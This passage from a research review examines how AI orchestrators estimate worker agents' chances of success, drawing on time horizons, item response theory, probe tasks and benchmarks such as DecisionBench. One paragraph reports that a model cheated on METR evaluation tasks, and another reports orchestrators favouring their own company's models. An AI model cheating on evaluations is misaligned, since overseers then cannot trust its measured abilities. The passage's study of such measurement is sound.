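An orchestrator's choices are ambiguous evidence of what it believes about other agents' abilities. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the much weaker Qwen3-8B as orchestrators on 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-level questions. Both could call GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, or either of two Qwen models, and the researchers told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time, while Qwen3-8B passed 73% of its work to GPT-5.

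Su and colleagues name two biases but appear to have swapped the labels in the appendix. In the introduction, they describe GPT-5's reliance on GPT-5-mini as self-enhancement bias, a preference for models from one's own family, and say that Qwen3-8B defaults to the strongest tool. In the appendix, they attribute self-enhancement bias to Qwen3-8B, although the tool it favors, GPT-5, is not a Qwen model, and they attribute "other-enhancement bias" to GPT-5 for preferring its own family. The introduction's version fits what the models did.

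In the main tests, GPT-5 gave most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. On average over three benchmarks, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task, itself 2.7 times and the other models almost never. So although the Qwen models got hardly any work, the 98% doesn't clearly show that GPT-5 trusts weaker models too little.

GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with only ordinary tools such as web search and a code interpreter, but 21.2% when it could also call other models. Its score also dropped by about 15 points or more on each of the other two benchmarks, one on finding and combining facts and one on customer service.

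GPT-5 may have overestimated GPT-5-mini, which would explain this pattern. It may also have tried too hard to follow the instruction to save money, as its average cost per task fell from 30 cents to 18 on the two benchmarks for which the researchers averaged costs. Or it may have combined the answers badly. Nobody asked GPT-5 how likely GPT-5-mini was to succeed, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The Qwen models were almost never used, which is equally hard to interpret because an orchestrator may ignore a worker whose ability it has judged correctly.

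Su and colleagues changed these habits by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that earns a high reward. Failed attempts earned nothing, while the reward for a successful one also depended on its cost, its duration and the user's tool preferences. Calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 per task to 1.6, with the rest of the work spread over cheaper models and tools. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 30.6% to 37.1%, while the average cost fell from about 28 cents to 9.

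The trained orchestrator also beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at directing models it had not seen in training, scoring 22.0% against their 16.4% and 17.8%. Each model came with a written description of its strengths, which the orchestrator had apparently learned to use, so it is less likely to have merely memorised which names to call. But Su and colleagues rewarded good outcomes rather than accurate estimates, and a model this small mostly hands work to stronger models. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether a strong orchestrator can learn to judge weak workers.

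*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness that Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, uses to run its agents. A harness is software that controls what a model sees, which tools it can use and when it can hand part of a job to another agent. On 22 business tasks with six models, delegation was reliable enough to use only with the two strongest, which scored 0.85 to 0.86 out of 1. This might seem to contradict the claim that stronger delegators do worse.

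The result probably doesn't involve any gap in ability, because the orchestrator and its workers were apparently copies of the same model. Ali and colleagues describe the harness as having a single setting for the model that does the work. If so, a stronger orchestrator also had stronger workers, and either could explain the better results. Ali and colleagues also work for Writer, which sells both the harness and one of the six models.

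### Whether a wider gap makes the error worse

Testing the capability claim requires stronger and weaker models to judge the same people or models, and some of these experiments did this. The chemistry study contradicts the claim. Borchers and colleagues repeated their predictions with WizardLM-2-7B, a small open model, and it overestimated the students by 45 points with little context and 55 with more. The much stronger GPT-4.1 was off by 33 and 47 points.

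Rankings of exam questions by difficulty only partly support the claim. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average correlation between estimated and actual difficulty rose from 0.04 for Llama2-7B to 0.44 for GPT-4.1, then fell to 0.34 for GPT-5. The fall was much steeper on SAT mathematics, where GPT-5 reached only 0.25, less than half the correlation of either GPT-4o or the far weaker Qwen2.5-32B. This is the best evidence here that a model can become too good at a task to judge what others find hard about it. But GPT-5 was the best of all 21 models on the medical exam, and part of its poor SAT mathematics result was noise, since averaging its estimates over four differently worded prompts raised the correlation to 0.40.

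A wider gap in ability helps a model judge a weaker model's work when it can see the weaker model's answer. Xiao and colleagues trained three Gemma models of different sizes to judge the smallest model's answers. The smallest model judged 68.7% of its own answers correctly, the middle model 81.7% and the largest 83.1%.

In the role-playing results, leaks increase and then decrease as models get larger and stronger. Within one family of Qwen models, leaks of foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest model Zhang tested to 83 in one about eleven times its size. Among Gemma models, they rose from 13 points to 70 and then fell to 46 in the largest. The strongest commercial models hardly leaked. Very small models may leak little because they can't use what they have read, while very strong ones may be able to avoid using it.

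The formula from the earnings experiment shows how both trends could exist at once. In it, the delegator's error equals a weight, *w*, times the gap between its own chance of success and the worker's. Suppose the worker has a 25% chance of success with the ledgers. A middling orchestrator with a 50% chance and a *w* of 0.8 would overestimate the worker's chance by 20 percentage points. For a strong orchestrator with a 95% chance, the gap is almost three times as wide, but with a *w* of 0.2 it would overestimate by only 14 points. If its *w* were also 0.8, it would overestimate by 56. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *w* for an orchestrator. As orchestrators become more capable, they get better at judging a fixed worker only if *w* falls proportionally faster than the gap grows.

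### From students to AI workers

Models probably find it easier to judge other models than to judge students, partly because models resemble each other. Li and colleagues found that the 21 models' difficulty rankings agreed more with one another than with the human rankings. Among the third of medical exam questions that people found hardest, about 70% were questions that nine out of ten models could answer. The questions a strong model finds easy are therefore a poor guide to what a medical student finds easy, but they may be a better guide to what another model can do.

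Xiao and colleagues found direct signs of such a shared pattern. With the answers hidden, the small model trained on eight models' records predicted success about two percentage points more accurately than versions each trained on one model's records. Part of what it learned about some models evidently applied to others.

An orchestrator might wrongly assume that a smaller model from its own family fails only on tasks that the orchestrator would also fail. GPT-5's heavy use of GPT-5-mini is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. To predict a worker's difficulties from its own, an orchestrator would also have to know which questions it gets wrong, and models seem to be poor at this. Li and colleagues tested whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to questions they themselves got wrong, and found an average AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5's was 0.67.

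Other differences make the student results look too optimistic. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, has one right answer and takes a few minutes. The ledger job takes about two hours, and success depends on which files the worker can open, what it notices and whether it recovers from mistakes. None of the student or MMLU studies involved work like that, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how far off an orchestrator will be. The studies do show that a model without a record of past results can be badly wrong about another agent.

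### A direct test

Xiao and colleagues came closest to testing a delegator's forecasts. Their trained models estimated the probability that a named model would answer a question correctly, before seeing its answer. But the two large models they compared were nearly equal in ability, and both had thousands of past answers to learn from. None of the studies above asked an ordinary orchestrator how likely a clearly weaker worker was to complete a job, then compared its estimate with the outcome.

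Such an experiment would need several orchestrators of different strength, at least one fixed worker and a few hundred jobs whose results a program can check. Each orchestrator would read the exact brief the worker will get, along with the worker's name and tools, and estimate the probability that the worker will succeed. It would say separately whether it would delegate the job, because that choice also depends on its tolerance for risk and so doesn't show whether its estimate is accurate.

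The worker would then attempt every job, including those the orchestrators would have kept, because results from delegated jobs alone would omit all the cases in which the orchestrators had underestimated it. It would also have to attempt each job many times. Even 20 attempts at a job with a 25% chance of success leave a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to judge a single forecast but matters far less in an average over hundreds of jobs.

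The average forecast minus the average success rate would show whether an orchestrator overestimates the worker, and the AUC would show how well it distinguishes jobs the worker can do from jobs it can't. The researchers would also have the orchestrators do the jobs themselves, to test whether their own ability distorts their forecasts. In the migration example, suppose an orchestrator succeeds with the ledgers 95% of the time and forecasts 80% for the worker, whose true rate is 25%. The forecast is 55 points above the worker's true rate and the orchestrator's own rate is 70 points above it, so *w* is 55/70, or about 0.79.

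A high *w* on one hard job could still mislead. An orchestrator that has no information about the worker might estimate 60% every time, like people who guess near the middle, and that would be too high for every hard job regardless of the orchestrator's own ability. The experiment should therefore include two sets of jobs on which the worker has the same 25% chance of success, one at which the orchestrator would nearly always succeed and one at which it would usually fail. If the orchestrator gives the worker better odds on the jobs it can do itself, it is treating its own ability as the norm. If it gives the same inflated odds on both sets, it mainly lacks information about the worker, and showing it the worker's past results should help.

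## Estimating what the task demands

An orchestrator without a record of its worker's results has little evidence except how hard the job seems to the orchestrator, which is a poor guide to whether another agent will succeed. It needs to describe the job in terms that apply to any agent. It also needs to know how much harm a failure would do, because even an easy job can do great damage if it goes wrong.

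### Difficulty and the cost of failure

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, four of which mainly concern difficulty. *Complexity* often rises with the number of steps and the sophistication of the reasoning. *Uncertainty* is ambiguity about the environment, the inputs or the chance of success. *Duration* ranges from an instant to weeks, and *contextuality* is how much outside information and history the task requires. The ledger job takes only two hours, but the discrepancy may have several causes, nobody knows where it is, and finding it requires knowing how the company books late invoices.

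Three other characteristics affect how much harm a failure would do. *Criticality* is how severe the consequences would be, *verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result, and *reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. The renaming is the worker's easiest job, but if the worker does it in the live database with no backup, one wrong field could break every report that uses it. A harder job on a copy of the data might be safer to delegate.

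A task can also be easier when the worker can check its own result, because it can then correct its mistakes. The worker can check the query this way, but not the ledgers.

A delegator can use the list to decide what to ask about a job, but the list doesn't produce an estimate. Tomašev and colleagues give no scale for any of the characteristics, and their definition of uncertainty includes the chance of success, which the delegator is trying to estimate.

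### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, puts the ability of an agent and the difficulty of a task on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The slope, a, sets how sharply P rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. Psychometricians call this slope the question's discrimination, which is different from a delegator's discrimination between jobs. They estimate θ, b and a from a table of who got which questions right. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

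Suppose the worker's ability is 0 and the slope is 1 for every job. The worker's chances of 98%, 90% and 25% then correspond to difficulties of −3.9 for the renaming, −2.2 for the query and 1.1 for the ledgers. An orchestrator with an ability of 3 would have chances of 99.9%, 99.5% and 87%. The same advantage in ability adds about two percentage points on the renaming, ten on the query and 62 on the ledgers. An orchestrator that has watched the worker do only easy jobs therefore has almost no evidence of the gap between them.

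A single ability can't represent a worker that writes good code but knows no bookkeeping. The usual extension gives each agent several abilities and each task a weight for each of them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)))

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on measure how much the task draws on each ability, and d is its overall difficulty. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a surplus of one makes up for a lack of another, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a worker that doesn't know how companies record invoices can't explain a late one, however well it searches files.

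### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Item response theory is hard for a delegator to use because the difficulty of a new job is unknown until several agents have tried it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for the task, which a delegator can at least guess in advance.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Where it can, METR pays professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

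P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the item response formula, with the logarithm of the human time t as the task's difficulty and the logarithm of h as the model's ability. The slope, β, varies by model rather than by task. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish much faster than people.

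Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one quantity to estimate:

P = 2^(−t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, the task length in human working time at which the agent succeeds half the time. If a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, then the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and T is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

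Suppose the orchestrator has a horizon of 12 hours and the worker a horizon of one hour. The ledger job takes two hours, so the orchestrator's chance of success is 2^(−2/12), or about 89%, and the worker's is 2^(−2/1), or 25%. If the orchestrator assumes that the worker will do as well as it would itself, it overestimates the worker by 64 percentage points. The error depends on the length of the job:

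| Time a person needs | Orchestrator (12-hour horizon) | Worker (1-hour horizon) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 94% | 50% | 44 |
| 2 hours | 89% | 25% | 64 |
| 4 hours | 79% | 6% | 73 |
| 12 hours | 50% | below 0.1% | 50 |

The gap between their success rates is widest on jobs of about four hours. On shorter jobs the worker also does well, and on much longer ones the orchestrator would doubt that it could succeed itself, which might make it more careful. It is most likely to misjudge the worker on jobs that are routine for it but take several times the worker's horizon.

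Real models have horizons this far apart. In its March note, METR put Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. In its January release of the current suite, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 106. The worker's chance of succeeding with the ledgers would be 7% at the low end of that interval and 46% at the high end.

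### Horizons for reliable work

A delegator usually wants much better odds than 50%. In the half-life model, the 80% horizon is the length t at which 2^(−t/T) equals 0.8, where T is the 50% horizon. That length is 0.322T, or about a third of the 50% horizon, because three stretches of work with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 0.8³, or 51%. The worker with a one-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds.

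The measured drop is steeper. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR warns that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

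In a February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the assumption of constant risk, persuaded by an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, P = 2^(−(t/T)^k), which is the half-life model when k = 1. He found k below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, so agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon and better on longer ones.

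With k at 0.6, the orchestrator's chance on the ledger job falls from 89% to 79%, and the worker's rises from 25% to 35%. The gap shrinks from 64 points to 44, which would still be a serious overestimate. On METR's own curve, Opus 4.6 also has less than an 80% chance on a two-hour task.

The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work, and an orchestrator that needs near-certainty can't get it from a published horizon. Ord notes that the 99% horizon from a Weibull curve is a twentieth of the one from METR's logistic curve, and that the data don't show which curve is right. METR estimated in its January note that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than its whole suite contains.

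### What a 25% chance means for one job

A success rate averaged over many tasks can hide large differences between them. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

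Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across the suite. When a model attempted a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. A worker with a 25% chance on two-hour jobs might therefore solve one such job in four every time and never solve the other three. In that case, an orchestrator that reassigned the ledgers to it after a failure would gain nothing.

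These differences could also explain why Hamilton's curves seemed to show a falling risk of failure. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same kind of curve. Hard tasks bring down the success rate early, and the tasks that survive to greater lengths are disproportionately easy for their length. A horizon curve alone can't show whether this is the cause or whether the risk actually falls as an agent works.

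Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task are more informative. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on four families of tasks. In 28 of the 36 combinations, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as in the half-life model. The other eight fitted a threshold better, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. A worker's flawless record on short versions of a job would be misleading if the real job were longer than that threshold.

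### Errors in the hours

To use any of these curves, an orchestrator has to estimate how long the job would take a person, and even specialists are bad at this. According to METR's March note, about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. If the ledger job could take from half an hour to eight hours, the half-life model puts the worker's chance of success between 71% for the shortest time and 0.4% for the longest. The uncertainty about the job's length is greater than the uncertainty about the worker's horizon.

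The estimate should also be based on how long the task would take someone new to the project. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a two-hour task is one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. If the company's own accountant would need two hours for the ledgers, a newcomer might need a day. The orchestrator should use the longer figure unless it can include the accountant's knowledge in the brief.

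Repetition also inflates the hours a task takes. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Renaming 5,000 fields from a list might take a person all day, but it is still a short task done many times. Its only difficulty is that a mistake in any one of them could spoil the result.

Even an accurate estimate of how long a task takes a human may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty for AI vary freely with human time and found that it barely changed between two and thirty minutes. The half-life model predicts that a worker with a one-hour horizon has a 98% chance of completing a two-minute task and a 71% chance of completing a thirty-minute one, but in METR's data tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rose with length again.

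### Errors in the horizons

The horizons of the strongest models are particularly uncertain. METR's suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. When METR left out the few public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

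Cheating can affect the result even more. In its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. An orchestrator's own horizon may therefore be harder to establish than that of an older, weaker worker, whose limits lie well inside the test's range.

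METR updated its evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Deciding which explanation of the ledgers to believe also takes judgement, so a time horizon measured on coding tasks could overstate the ability of both the orchestrator and the worker.

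### Tasks that are hard for one agent and easy for another

A horizon measured on one kind of work may be far too long for another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas like self-driving and operating a computer. According to METR's January note, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for the worker, its one-hour horizon would shrink to about a minute, and it would have almost no chance with the ledgers if it had to read them by clicking through an accounting program.

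In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a person is barely related to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded at them. For jobs like these, an orchestrator that estimated difficulty from price would do no better than guessing.

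Difficulty can also differ between two similar models. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, on the public tasks that the older model had not fully mastered. On an AI research task involving reinforcement learning for a small chat model, Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. On a local research task, both always failed. If Opus 4.6 were delegating to Opus 4.5 and judged difficulty by its own results, it would correctly expect Opus 4.5 to fail the local research task but wrongly expect it to succeed at the AI research task.

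A single difficulty for each task can't fully represent such differences. If agents differ only in ability and every curve has the same slope, any task that is harder for one agent is harder for all of them. The orchestrator could then rank the jobs by how hard it finds them and just lower its estimates for the worker. That correction fails when agents have different strengths, because a worker that knows bookkeeping but not databases may find the query the harder job.

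### Scoring the abilities a task requires

Another approach is to rate how much each task demands of several abilities. To do this, Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or sets of rating criteria, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Scales++* (2025), which later used the method, lists 16 of the dimensions, including logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and several kinds of knowledge. In that paper, GPT-4o rated each task from 0 to 5 on every dimension.

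In an invented example, the renaming might get a 1 for both identifying relevant information and critical thinking, while the ledger job gets a 4 for both. A worker strong in quantitative reasoning might still fail at the ledgers because it can't tell which entries matter. Because these ratings describe the task itself, a delegator could rate a new job before anyone attempts it. An ordinary difficulty estimate depends partly on which agents took the test.

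Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to train a predictor of whether an AI system will succeed at a particular task. They report that it predicts success well even for tasks and benchmarks outside its training data.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. Language models labelled the abilities each question needed, and experts reviewed the list of abilities and spot-checked the labels. The researchers then estimated 41 models' abilities from their right and wrong answers, using a small neural network in place of the sum in the formula above. They built the network so that a higher ability could never lower the predicted chance of success.

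The predictions for unseen questions had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 on a different one (0.5 is chance). These figures don't show how well calibrated the predictions were. Because the predictions covered 41 models, a high AUC may also come partly from distinguishing strong models from weak ones, which doesn't help an orchestrator decide which jobs to give its only worker.

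The estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions, so a detailed job description is useful only if somebody has tested the worker on each ability it lists. The tests also consisted of self-contained mathematics questions. METR found in its original paper that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information themselves, and the ledger job has both problems.

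An orchestrator that rates jobs against a rubric may still let its own knowledge affect the ratings. If it sees at once that late invoices explain the difference, it may give the ledger job a 1 for identifying relevant information, although a worker would have to search thousands of entries to find those invoices. The rubric's focus on what the task requires should help, but neither study tested whether a stronger rater underestimates those requirements.

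## Measuring the delegatee: profiles, probe tasks and track records

Even a precise description of the ledger job won't help an orchestrator that doesn't know what its worker can do. The easiest evidence to get is what the worker's developer has published. Better evidence comes from measuring the worker on a range of tasks, giving it well-chosen test questions, or keeping a record of its past assignments. Any of these sources can mislead a delegator about a hard job.

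### Published descriptions

A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, as set out by its developer. An agent card has a similar purpose for agents that find each other over a network. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, it is a machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, address, login requirements and skills, with a short description of each skill. An orchestrator can use it to find an agent that offers to reconcile accounts. But the standard fields don't include a success rate, and whoever runs the agent writes the descriptions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that delegators verify skills through digital certificates. A certificate can show who vouches for a claim, but its value as evidence depends on how the skill was tested.

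Model cards usually report success rates, but on tasks the developer chose. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled descriptions of 11 models from model cards and public leaderboards. They used two benchmarks to describe how well Claude Opus 4.7 follows the required format when it calls a tool. Anthropic had reported a score of 77.3% on one. They found no score for the model on the other, so they estimated it from an earlier model, Opus 4.1, which had scored about 70%. An orchestrator that relied on this entry would be judging Opus 4.7 partly by the older model's performance.

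### Measured profiles

Gao and colleagues then tested whether an orchestrator chooses better models when it has better information about them. Each of 11 models from seven companies acted as orchestrator on 425 tasks from three benchmarks: research questions that require tools (GAIA), customer-service conversations (τ-bench), and sequences of function calls (BFCL). The orchestrator could work alone or send part of a task to any of its peers, the other ten models, which saw only the orchestrator's written request. The experiment had five versions, for a total of 23,375 task runs.

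The researchers had run the models beforehand on a separate fifth of the tasks. A program labelled each step of each run with one of seven skills, such as information retrieval or numerical computation, and calculated how often each model succeeded on tasks that used each skill. At the main experiment's average price per task, such a profile would cost roughly $15 per model.

The best peer for a delegation was the one with the highest measured success rate on the skill the orchestrator had mostly been using so far. Choosing at random among ten peers would pick the best one about 10% of the time.

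| What the orchestrator had | Delegations scored | Sent to the best peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the peers only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Curated public descriptions in the prompt, full versions on request | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two AI judges in the prompt, full versions on request | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured statistics in the prompt, full versions on request | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured statistics on request only | 122 | 29.5% |

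Orchestrators that knew only the delegatees' names did little better than chance, and curated public descriptions made their choices worse. Measured statistics helped, especially when they were left out of the prompt and the orchestrator had to look them up. Gao and colleagues suggest that when the prompt includes a list, the orchestrator matches against the names in it instead of reading the full profiles.

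That explanation rests on few cases, since the 29.5% amounts to 36 delegations. Even if every delegation were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the last two rows of the table about 7% of the time. The delegations weren't independent, because a few busy orchestrators made many of them.

The improvement over names alone is too large to be chance, but it has more than one possible cause. Every orchestrator with profiles was also told to delegate when a peer had a materially higher success rate, and not when the gain was worth less than the cost. Orchestrators with only names didn't get this instruction, which could by itself have made the others more selective.

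The definition of the best peer is also rough. Of the 832 scored delegations by orchestrators with profiles, 688 had the same skill label, a default for tool calls that fit no other category. The scores also leave out many delegations. For the condition where statistics were available only on request, the reported delegation rates imply about 380 delegations, about three times the number scored. Gao and colleagues don't explain the gap.

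### Better choices without better results

Average task quality hardly changed. Providing statistics on request, instead of names alone, changed it from 40.7% to 40.8% on GAIA, from 69.5% to 69.4% on τ-bench, and from 53.6% to 53.9% on BFCL. None of the four kinds of profile had a statistically detectable effect.

Gao and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The orchestrators rarely delegated, so choosing better peers could affect only a small part of the work. The descriptions may be a poor guide to which peer suits a task, since the two AI judges agreed only moderately on how models ranked across skills (a correlation of 0.54). And descriptions in the prompt may have drawn attention away from the fuller profiles.

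The first reason is probably enough to explain the result. There were about 380 delegations over 4,675 tasks, or one for every twelve tasks. If the share going to the best peer rose by 15 percentage points across all of them, about 60 more delegations went to the best peer. Even if each of those turned a failure into a success, average quality would rise by only 1.3 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The flat averages are therefore weak evidence that choosing the right worker doesn't matter.

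Orchestrators with profiles also delegated less. On GAIA the rate fell from 0.41 delegations per task with names alone to 0.19 with statistics on request, and the average cost fell from 21.1 cents to 19.9. The statistics may have helped some orchestrators recognise work they should keep, but the added instruction could have had the same effect.

The results differed widely between orchestrators, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA when it could look up statistics, and the share of its delegations that went to the best peer rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA with every kind of profile, by 4.5 to 6.8 points. Each combination had only one run, so some of these differences may be noise.

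Gao and colleagues calculated a ceiling on how much delegation could improve. They took the tasks that orchestrators had attempted knowing only their peers' names, and hypothetically assigned each one to the peer with the best success rate on the main skill involved. If the peer then succeeded at that rate, average quality would rise by 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL.

The calculation assumes that the orchestrator always identifies the skill correctly, that the new tasks are as hard as those in the profile, that the peer gets all the context it needs, and that coordination adds no overhead. If peers achieved only 70% of their measured success rates, the gains would shrink to 15, 6 and 19 points. The highest of several noisy success rates also tends to overestimate the true rate. However, Gao and colleagues point out that sending different steps of a task to different peers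 could raise the ceiling.

Most of the possible gain comes from weak orchestrators delegating to stronger models. MiniMax-M2.5 could go from 17% to 80% on GAIA, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, had almost nothing to gain. An orchestrator like the one in the migration, whose workers are all weaker than it is, instead needs to know whether a cheap worker is good enough for a job. DecisionBench didn't require any orchestrator to make that estimate.

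### Preference for the same company's models

The orchestrators' choices also depended on which company made each peer. GPT-5.5 sent about 19 of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, the only other OpenAI model available, which is 3.65 times as many as random choice would have sent. Gemini 3 Flash and both DeepSeek models chose their own company's other model 1.5 to 1.9 times as often as chance. The Anthropic models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other model less often than chance.

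Gao and colleagues call this self-preference and compare it to AI judges favouring their own writing. But their baseline is random choice, and if GPT-5.4 was the best peer for many of those jobs, GPT-5.5 was right to choose it. GPT-5's heavy use of GPT-5-mini in the ToolOrchestra experiments is ambiguous in the same way. Hiding the models' names and showing only their results would reveal whether the name influences the choice.

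### A small set of probe tasks

A *probe task* is a task with a known answer, given to an agent to find out what it can do. A few well-chosen tasks may be enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built what they call a capability fingerprint from 48 questions. Their system uses it to decide how many copies of a single model should work on a question in different roles. The system doesn't choose among workers, but it relies on the same kind of estimate that a delegator needs.

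The questions cover code, quantitative reasoning, basic mathematics and general knowledge. To rank them by difficulty, the researchers gave 240 benchmark questions to four models of increasing strength, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5. They kept a question only if, whenever a weaker model got it right, every stronger model did too. This produced four levels of difficulty, from questions that all four models got right to questions that only GPT-5 got right. Each area has three questions per level, or 12 in total, and a model's fingerprint is its record of right and wrong answers.

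The test took three strong models about 40,000 tokens on average. Wang and colleagues calculate that using smaller teams would save that many tokens after 28 questions. Their calculation excludes the resources used to train the system.

A separate program combines the fingerprint with the text of a new question to predict how often the model will answer it correctly. Wang and colleagues compared these predictions with actual success rates over ten attempts. On 28 questions that the program had not seen, the predicted and actual rates had a rank correlation of 0.63 and differed by 23 percentage points on average. An error of that size could make the worker's 25% chance on the ledgers look like 48%. The program's training data also included data from the models in this test, so the test doesn't show how well the program predicts a new model's success rates.

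Even so, the fingerprint was more useful than a description. Replacing it with a written summary of the model's size and characteristics lowered the system's average accuracy on three benchmarks by 3.1 points and doubled its token use. Removing all information about the model lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 3.0 points. DecisionBench also found that descriptions were a poor substitute for measured results.

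The way Wang and colleagues chose the questions limits what a fingerprint can show. They discarded any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, so the remaining questions make ability look more orderly than it is. Irregular cases like these misled people in the study by Vafa and colleagues. GPT-5 answered every question in the set correctly, so a worker at least as strong could get full marks without revealing its limits. All the questions are also short and self-contained, unlike the ledger job.

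### Scoring a worker on a task it has never tried

Another way to use probes is to look only at those that resemble the new task. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, tested six workers on 55,676 probes covering code, mathematics, planning, tool use and general knowledge. For each new piece of work, their system compares its text with the probes and calculates a weighted average:

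estimated success = (weight₁ × result₁) + (weight₂ × result₂) + …

Each result is 1 if the worker passed the probe and 0 if it failed, and the weights add up to 1. Probes that closely resemble the new work get much more weight. Probes that are near-duplicates of each other get less, so that a hundred versions of one exercise don't dominate the estimate. If three probes resemble the ledger job, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worker passed only the first, its estimated chance of success would be 50%.

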